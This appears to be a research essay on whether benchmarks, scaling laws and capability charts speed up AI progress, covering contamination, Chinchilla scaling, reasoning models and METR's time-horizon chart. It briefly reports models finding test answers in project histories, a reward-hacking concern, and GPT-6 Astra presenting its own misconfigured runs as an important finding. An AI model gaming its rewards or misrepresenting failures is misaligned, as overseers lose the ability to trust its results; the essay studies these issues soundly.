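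Faults like these do more harm in training than in measurement. A model that finds the answer in a project's history during a test gets too high a score, but if it does so during training, it is rewarded and becomes more likely to look for such shortcuts again. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this problem, reward hacking, as one of their main concerns, and one founder said preventing it took "many many iterations". A company that trained on a faulty public benchmark without checking it could end up with a worse model.

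Companies can also raise their published scores by choosing which results to release. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, and each has an 80% chance of solving each task in a 500-task benchmark. If their successes are independent, the best of the ten will score about 82.8% on average. Publishing only that result would suggest a gain of almost three points when there was none. Real versions of a model tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller, but a company can also choose among many benchmarks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audits, its checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. This would make faulty tasks and leaks easier to spot, but it wouldn't reveal versions that a company tested privately and never released.

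Models are less likely to have memorized the answers to tests built from private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from software that the company licensed from real businesses. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts in September. That is less than half the top score on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap doesn't measure contamination, because Real-SWE has very few tasks and they may be harder. They involve matters such as billing and tax, sometimes across several connected programs.

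### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on work done by its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%.

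The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check of whether the experiment ran and produced a report might have missed this mistake.

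In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compares two models released in November that were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded work, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

So two models with nearly the same benchmark results can differ a lot in how useful they are to a particular employer. GPT-6.2 Astra also did no better than GPT-6 Astra had in October, although it scored higher on the index. We would expect this result if OpenAI's latest improvements were mainly in the kinds of work that benchmarks cover, assuming the tasks and grading stayed the same.

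But the comparison can't show why the gap arose. Two models can tie overall and still have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the whole index but three points behind on software. Strength in mathematics does little to help a model design a chart.

The sample is small, too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the October test had 11 tasks. If each task counts equally, failing one completely lowers the score by nine points, so two tasks could produce a gap of this size. The grades also reflect what one organization wants, including its taste in graphics.

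The models ranked differently on another test of realistic work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it was weak at software engineering. Epoch AI's result is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trained for tests more than Anthropic did.

### When practice carries over

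Models have also improved quickly on work that people judge. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at first matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

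A model can't get these results by memorizing the answers to a coding test or exploiting a flaw in its scoring program. Better software around the models explains some of the rise, and developers may have trained on similar projects with another AI model as the judge. Even so, much of the past year's improvement must be real, and it extends well beyond tasks with simple right answers.

Training on test-like tasks is most likely to produce a general ability when a high score requires doing what people want the model to do, and when the tasks vary but use the same skills. To fix bugs in many unfamiliar programs, for example, a model has to read code, diagnose the problem and check its own work, all of which are useful elsewhere. For this reason, Barber and Denain's interviewees looked for tasks that share skills.

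Training on a test will probably produce a narrower ability if the scoring leaves out something important. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many repairs may pass the tests while only some are well designed. If every passing repair earns the same reward, training doesn't favour good design. How well training transfers may also depend on the subject. The founder of one startup said that practice in mathematics doesn't transfer as well to other abilities, though this is one person's impression. A controlled experiment would train two copies of a model with the same compute, include test-like tasks in only one copy's training, and compare both on work that neither had practised.

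If practice on SWE-bench's tasks taught a model to repair all kinds of software two months early, the benchmark would have sped up the capability itself, and programmers everywhere would get a useful tool sooner. If the model learned only the habits of 12 Python projects, the benchmark would have brought forward only a high score and some help for those projects, and the compute might have done more good elsewhere. But even an improvement confined to programming could speed up AI companies' research on everything else, because they use their models to write their own code.

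## How much computing did the published scaling laws save?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on much more. The wrong choice wastes money, and few developers can afford to try both at full size. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for choosing, and the builders of several very large models seem to have followed it, at least loosely. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a different rule and showed that it gave a better model for the same compute. Other developers could use it as soon as they read it. Its effect is easier to estimate than a benchmark's, because both rules are formulas.

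### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to DeepMind's results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

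Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND operations. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If C is fixed, doubling the model's size therefore halves the text it can train on. The loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, a slightly larger model would gain as much from its size as it lost from training on less text. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text.

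### Two rules for the same budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reached a very different answer. They found that the best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". By their estimate, a developer with 100 times more compute should make the model about 29 times larger but use only about 3.5 times as much text.

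Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, the smallest models did badly because they could not learn enough, and the largest because they had seen too little text. The best size lay in between and grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. In practice, the new rule comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter.

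DeepMind then tested the rule at full scale. It had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, it trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Chinchilla's overall score already beat the 63.4% that Steinhardt's forecasters had predicted for 2023.

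The comparison isn't perfect, because DeepMind also switched to a better training algorithm and slightly changed the mix of text, and it had only one pair of models at this scale. But the result matched what the smaller experiments had predicted, and Chinchilla also beat much larger models from other companies.

### Why the first rule was off

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it toward the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for about 130 billion tokens and took some measurements early in those runs, before the learning rate fell. This made short training look worse than it was.

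Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation and found that it accounts for little. They began by reproducing the 2020 experiment, which gave an exponent of about 0.85 for model size. (Kaplan's team had found 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each step.) Then they corrected the method step by step:

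| Correction | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size, without lowering the rate | 0.50 to 0.52 |

Kaplan's runs all began with a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose gradually. Many small models should have nearly finished training by the end of it, so they seemed to need more text than they did. As a result, the need for text appeared to grow only slowly with compute.

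Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause that overlaps with the first correction. The 2020 study had left out embedding parameters, the numbers a model uses to represent each token in its vocabulary. These can be half of a small model's parameters but are a negligible share of a very large one's, so leaving them out bends the trend only for small models. Pearce and Song trained five models with at most 5 million parameters each and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

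Both explanations depend on the small size of the models in the 2020 study. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, and many were far smaller. At that size, details that hardly matter in a model like GPT-3 changed the slope of the line, which developers then extended by a factor of 100 or more.

### What GPT-3 could have been

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. That took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. The best size for the same budget is therefore the square root of 3.15 × 10²³/120, or about 51 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens.

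The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much better that model would have been. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication that partly reconstructed DeepMind's data, disputed the original constants and the stated confidence in them. Pearce and Song list the corrected values as E = 1.817, A = 482.0, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For GPT-3's size and data, these give a loss of 1.817 + 0.059 + 0.132 = 2.008. Limited data added 0.132 to the loss, more than twice the 0.059 added by limited model size. For the smaller model, the loss is 1.817 + 0.091 + 0.084 = 1.992.

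Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so even a difference of 0.016 represents a significant amount of compute. Under the 20-token rule, a model could match GPT-3's predicted loss with about 40 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens, using 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.6. With DeepMind's original constants, the best possible split between parameters and tokens gives a gain of 2.4.

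The same calculation for other large models gives gains that depend heavily on how far each developer had gone toward size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
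| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

These gains are approximate because the constants come from DeepMind's text and from models no larger than 16 billion parameters. But they suggest that most developers would have cut their computing by a factor of two or three, and some by less.

### Published estimates of the saving

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared the 2020 and 2022 scaling rules directly. For each compute budget, they found the lowest loss under the 2020 rule, then calculated how much compute the 2022 rule would need to match it. The 2022 rule would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and by a factor of 4 at the scale of Google's PaLM.

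Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for all the efficiency gains in training language models between 2012 and 2023. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, they reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from older networks to transformers accounts for 352-fold, a better split of computing between model size and training text for 3.7-fold, and smaller improvements together for 2.6-fold. Because these factors multiply, they are best compared by their logarithms, which puts the better split at about 16% of the progress. The total is very uncertain. One of their checks gives anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, depending on how they extrapolate the advantage of transformers.

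The 4-fold and 3.7-fold estimates apply to very different compute budgets, so they don't confirm each other. PaLM used nearly 200 times as much compute as the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues chose. Their published formula gives a gain of about 11-fold at GPT-3's budget and about 26-fold at PaLM's. These gains are larger because they read the 2020 rule as recommending far larger models than anyone built. On that reading, a model with GPT-3's budget would have had about 510 billion parameters and been trained on only 100 billion tokens. OpenAI built a model a third of that size and trained it on three times as much text.

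Ho and colleagues, by contrast, consider the mixes used for GPT-3 and PaLM close to what the 2020 rule recommends. The rule can be read in different ways because Kaplan's team stated it for an idealized run that uses about half the compute of a practical one. Under any reading, a developer's gain depends on the recipe it was actually using. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed one rule and then the other, but acknowledge that it is unclear what recipe many of them used, so the estimate "does not provide causal evidence". For the models in the table, whose sizes and data are public, a 3.7-fold gain looks high.

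### From compute to months

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, developers would wait ln 3.7/ln 4.1 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months, for 3.7 times more compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a 3.7-fold saving equals 1.9 halvings, or about 15 months of algorithmic progress. Their confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, so the saving could equal 9 to 26 months of progress.

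The 11 and 15 months are two ways to value the same saving, so they shouldn't be added together. If anything, the real delay without the rule would have been shorter than either, because developers were getting more compute and better algorithms at the same time. Their effective compute was growing about 11.6-fold a year (4.1 × 2.8). At that rate, they would make up a 3.7-fold loss in a little over six months. For a developer with GPT-3's mix, a 1.6- to 2.4-fold gain is worth about two to four months.

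Eleven to 15 months is a rough upper limit for a developer who followed the 2020 rule closely, could make up the loss in only one way, and would never have found the error without reading about it. But DeepMind would have known about the error even without publishing, and its rivals gained only the time they would have needed to find it themselves.

If a rival had discovered the better split a year later, its models in the meantime would have been worse than the ones it actually built. But it could then have trained its next model with the better split and made up most of the lost time. A better recipe therefore differs from money or chips, where an early advantage can keep growing.

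### Would someone else have found the error?

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that their laws contradicted each other at large scale. The compute law predicted a lower loss than a model could reach with as little text as their rule recommended. They estimated that at least one law would fail by roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG used almost exactly the estimated amount of compute. Kaplan's team also noted that Joel Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that text should grow faster than model size, the opposite of the 2020 rule.

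The experiments needed to find the error also took little compute. Porian and colleagues got the right exponent with at most 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Their work was easier because they already knew which answer to look for. Still, a company about to spend millions of dollars on a single model had a strong reason to check the recipe first, and a stronger one as budgets grew.

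Yet the error went uncorrected for the 26 months between the two papers. In that time Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia all built models that were much too large for their training text. BigScience, an open research collaboration, even ran its own scaling study to plan its model BLOOM and still missed the problem. Its fitted laws gave a best size of 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). BigScience treated this size as an upper limit and chose 176 billion parameters, but nothing in the study indicated that the best model was much smaller still.

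No public evidence shows that another company had found the better split by March 2022, although a company that found it would have had little reason to announce it. Given the warnings, the low cost of checking and the money at stake, at least one of DeepMind's rivals would probably have found it on its own within six to twelve months. Publication probably made the models those rivals trained in 2022 and 2023 arrive two to six months earlier, but it has probably had almost no effect on when today's models arrived.

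The savings also went mainly to the largest developers. The two rules give similar results for small compute budgets and diverge as budgets grow, so a university laboratory had little to gain. The largest developers were also best able to run their own experiments, which is another reason to expect that the advantage from publication was brief.

### How fast developers changed course

Some developers acted on the new rule within months. BigScience was already training BLOOM when the DeepMind paper appeared, so it was too late to make the largest model smaller. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the team responded by training its large models on another 25 billion tokens, reusing text the models had already seen. This was a minor correction for a model with 176 billion parameters.

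*BloombergGPT* (2023), published a year after the DeepMind paper, explains that the financial company Bloomberg used the new scaling laws to choose the size of its model. The team had about 700 billion tokens of text, too few for its compute budget under the 20-token rule. It settled on 50 billion parameters, which meant at most 14 tokens per parameter in a single pass through the text, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

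These cases show that developers read the paper and changed their plans because of it, which is more direct evidence than we have for most benchmarks. But neither model was among the most capable of its time. The companies with the most capable models soon became more secretive, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size in 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI learned the better split from DeepMind or had already found it.

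Bloomberg's experience also shows that a shortage of text can limit the savings. A developer can shrink a model immediately but may need months to collect several times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their rule required far more training data than anyone was using, and that the data had to be good. Developers without enough text could not get the full 3.7-fold gain, even if they knew the rule.

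### Is 20 tokens per parameter still the rule?

The result has held up well for the question DeepMind asked. Porian's team found a best ratio of 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on one dataset and 11 to 22 on another. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper were ambiguous. Three ways of counting the parameters give sizes that differ by up to 15.2%, but all three lead to a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

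Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every size was more harmful, because it made the ratio drift as compute grew. Leaving out the embeddings has much the same effect, which fits the explanation for the error in the 2020 rule.

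However, developers now consider the cost of running a model as well as how to get the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so smaller models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how some developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to reduce this cost.

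The formula lets them estimate how much extra compute this takes. With the corrected constants, a model half the size of the 51-billion-parameter one that suits GPT-3's budget could reach the same loss if it trained on about 2.6 times as much text, or roughly 100 tokens per parameter. Training would take 29% more compute, but every later use of the model would take half as much. A company with many customers would quickly save more compute than the extra training used. A smaller model also needs less compute for the many attempts involved in trial-and-error training.

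Few developers of popular models would now follow the 2022 paper's 20-token rule exactly, but they can use the paper's formula to decide how far to depart from the rule. Other advances have also become more important. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more training compute, though those models cost much more to run.

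### Did the 2020 law slow AI down?

If the 2022 paper sped up AI by correcting the 2020 paper's mistake, the 2020 paper may have slowed AI down until then by spreading it. Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Pearce and Song say the difference between the 2020 and 2022 laws led developers to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently.

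Developers might have made better choices without any scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that hardware limits usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was efficient. That habit was closer to the best split under the 2022 rule than the advice that replaced it. If developers had kept it, the models of 2020 and 2021 might have been smaller and better for the same compute. At the 1.6-fold to 2.9-fold losses in the table (using the corrected constants), following the advice would have set each affected developer back two to five months.

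That estimate is probably too high for the law's own effect. Developers might have built large models anyway for other reasons, including publicity. On Gundlach's reading, GPT-3 and PaLM were less skewed toward size than the law recommended, so their builders didn't simply follow it. The oversized models also had some lasting value. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the desire to build them led to substantial engineering innovation, which companies could later use for better-balanced models.

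The 2020 paper also found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows, and the later correction did not change that result. A developer who split the budget badly between model size and training data could still get a much better model by spending ten times more. If this finding persuaded companies to raise their budgets sooner, the extra compute could easily have outweighed a two-fold loss of efficiency. The 2020 paper may therefore have sped up AI overall, even though its advice on model size was wrong.

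## Do scaling curves and capability charts attract money and effort?

The 2020 scaling-law paper could have led companies to spend more by making large models look less risky. Suppose a company can train a model for $100 million, and will earn $130 million if the model works as hoped and nothing if it doesn't. If its managers put the chance of success at 60%, they expect to earn $78 million and should not train it. If results from a series of small test models fit a curve closely and the managers raise the chance to 90%, they expect to earn $117 million and should go ahead, and by building the model they make the forecast come true.

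A shared forecast can also help companies that depend on one another. Few would build an AI chip factory without expecting customers several years later, or plan an enormous model without expecting the chips to be available. If they all trust the same scaling curve, they can start at the same time. But a scaling law removes only part of the risk, because it predicts how well a model will guess the next token, not whether anyone will pay for the model.

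### Moore's law as a schedule

People who think forecasts can fulfil themselves usually point to computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the prediction to a doubling every two years. By the 1990s Moore was calling his prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chipmaker believed it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't match the predicted pace.

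A new generation of chips needs new lenses, light-sensitive chemicals, measuring instruments and design software, mostly from different companies. A lens maker that is ready a year before the chemical makers has to wait a year to sell its lenses. From 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, organized a roadmap that listed what the industry would need over the next 15 years and which problems had no known solution. Suppliers could then aim for the same date. In the second half of the 1990s, new generations began to arrive about every two years instead of every three. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who studies chip prices, links the change partly to this coordination.

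Three generations of chips take six years at two years each, compared with nine at the old pace, which puts chips three years ahead of the old schedule. If joint planning accounted for a third of that gain, it brought chips forward by about a year. Its true share could easily be much smaller, because chipmakers were also competing fiercely for a booming computer market.

Ethan Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) compared the idea that Moore's law was self-fulfilling with the chip industry's history. It found that foreign competition seems to have been critical to keeping up the pace when chips first became very dense, well before the industry roadmap existed. Exponential progress also occurs without a famous forecast. Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013) studied the costs of 62 technologies, many of them industrial chemicals, and found that exponential curves described them well.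 Moore's law probably sped up progress in chips mainly after the industry had turned it into a detailed plan, with a specification and a date for each supplier.

### What the 2020 curves did to budgets

Language models were growing quickly before the scaling-law paper. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion a year later. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG 18 days after the paper appeared, too soon for the paper to have prompted it.

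Microsoft had already made its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, partly in response to what a rival could do. In a June 2019 email released in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead, and that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. OpenAI may have shown Microsoft early scaling results in private, but a company can show investors such results whether or not it publishes them.

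OpenAI's researchers had the curves first and acted on them. Several people worked on both the scaling-law paper and GPT-3, and according to the GPT-3 paper, training models of many sizes let the team test whether the smooth trend continued. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The pattern was also public before 2020. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI in 2020, has said he first noticed it while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014, and Baidu researchers published their own scaling results in 2017.

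Developers have used scaling as an argument for spending. Sam Altman wrote in February 2025 that one can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains. Anthropic, which several of the 2020 paper's authors helped to found, was trying to raise billions of dollars in 2023. According to TechCrunch, it told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. But people raising money use whichever arguments work, and these statements don't show that investors would otherwise have refused. By 2023 investors had also seen ChatGPT attract an enormous number of users.

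The discovery of smooth scaling may have brought very large models forward by six months to a year, because OpenAI would probably have been more cautious without it. Publishing the discovery probably sped everyone else up by only one to three months. GPT-3 appeared four months later, and a working model was much better evidence for a skeptical executive than a trend extrapolated from small models.

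### OpenAI's chart of thinking time

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published two plots of its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Accuracy rose with the compute spent on trial-and-error training in one plot, and with the compute used to think about each problem in the other. Both trends were roughly straight lines against the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points.

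OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and hid the model's full reasoning. A rival could learn that the approach worked and kept working with more compute, but not how to do it or what it cost. That still helps a company decide which research ideas to pursue when it doesn't have enough people to pursue them all.

Rivals quickly released reasoning models of their own. DeepSeek released a preview of its model on November 20, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, with its own chart showing that accuracy rose as the reasoning got longer. Alibaba released a reasoning model on November 28, and Google on December 19. DeepSeek released the full R1 model and published its method on January 20, 2025, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi k1.5 the same day. In its paper, DeepSeek credits OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the reasoning.

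Sixty-nine days is very little time to start from nothing, though, and there is good evidence that work began earlier. DeepSeek had published the training algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's chart. Reuters described OpenAI's secret reasoning project in July. In August, researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind reported that extra computing while answering could, on some problems, let a model beat one 14 times larger. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei named Anthropic and DeepSeek among the companies that had found this kind of training to work.

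Rivals could also learn a lot from o1 itself, since anyone could pay to use it and see that its answers improved with longer reasoning. Perhaps the whole announcement brought rival reasoning models forward by two to four months, and the chart alone by a few weeks.

o1 gave chip suppliers a new argument in November 2024, when some investors feared that larger models were no longer improving as much as before. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told them on an earnings call that giving models more time to think was another way to scale, and cited o1 as the example. Two months later, R1 seemed to need so few chips that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion in a year, and Meta kept its plan to spend $60 to $65 billion, mostly on data centers. Public results affected share prices much more than they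 affected the budgets of companies that had their own results to consult.

### How METR builds its chart

METR's time-horizon chart, which first appeared in March 2025, has become the best-known picture of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has only an estimate.) An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

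p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually spends much less time on them. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

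METR originally found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days (about seven months) since 2019. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and got the same long-run figure, though recent progress was faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. They report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

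### How far to trust the curve

METR's estimates for individual models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the older tasks were nearly saturated and included few long ones. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

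In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the human completion times behind METR's chart. METR recruited testers mostly through its staff's professional contacts, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. When METR compared similar testers with its own engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin concludes that the chart can't be fixed.

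If every human time is five times too long, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. The trend is distorted only if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose one-minute tasks are timed correctly, but tasks timed at ten hours would take an expert only two. The real range is then 6.9 doublings instead of 9.2, and a doubling time of seven months should have been a little over nine. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

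A bigger problem for investors is that the tasks are unlike most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extends the METR trend to September 2026 using Epoch AI's index and gets tasks of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. OpenAI's estimate, based on work its own staff gave to models, is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The comparison is harsh because the 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation and some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, METR's results also suggest a gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models have since come much closer to that standard.

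So the chart is good evidence that AI is improving fast at software tasks a program can score, but poor evidence of how much paid work a model can take over. An investor who uses it to estimate how much paid work models can do will expect too much revenue too soon.

### What investors have done with it

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article from April 2026, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. It reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centers, hoping to continue the upward trend, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. The article doesn't name an investor who bought because of the chart, or a data center that a company would not have built without it.

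The timing is evidence against METR's chart having had a large effect on investment. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. By early February, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had planned to invest a combined total of about $320 billion in a year. The boom was already well under way when the chart came out in March, though the chart could have helped to sustain the later increases.

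The chart probably did more to persuade people outside the industry. Witkin quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the chart was many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Some of those people presumably went to work in AI or bought shares, while others went into AI safety or asked politicians to act.

### Do developers aim at it?

Some people worry more that companies will treat the chart as a target. In *Cole Wyeth's Shortform*, a discussion thread running since 2024, Wyeth (2024) calls it approximately the last benchmark companies should optimize, because it rewards AI systems for working independently for long periods on tasks close to AI research. Companies could run similar tests privately, but a public comparison gives them a reason to compete.

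Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's paper, replied that the world would look different if the chart mainly drew investment toward AI that improves itself. Companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and public or leaked roadmaps would aim for a 16-hour horizon by a given quarter. Kwa thinks chipmakers gained from Moore's law because they could plan for the next generation, which is much harder with time horizons. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, added that ordinary users don't know or care about benchmark results, and that OpenAI's interest in long tasks has nothing to do with METR's benchmark.

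Kwa is right that the semiconductor roadmap gave lens makers a specification, while the chart doesn't show a developer how to reach a 50-hour time horizon. But the signs Kwa lists would appear only if the chart's effect were large. A company could shift a few researchers toward longer tasks to get a better place on the chart, and no outsider would know. Kwa and Barak also have obvious reasons to prefer their answers, since Kwa made the chart and Barak works for a company accused of chasing it.

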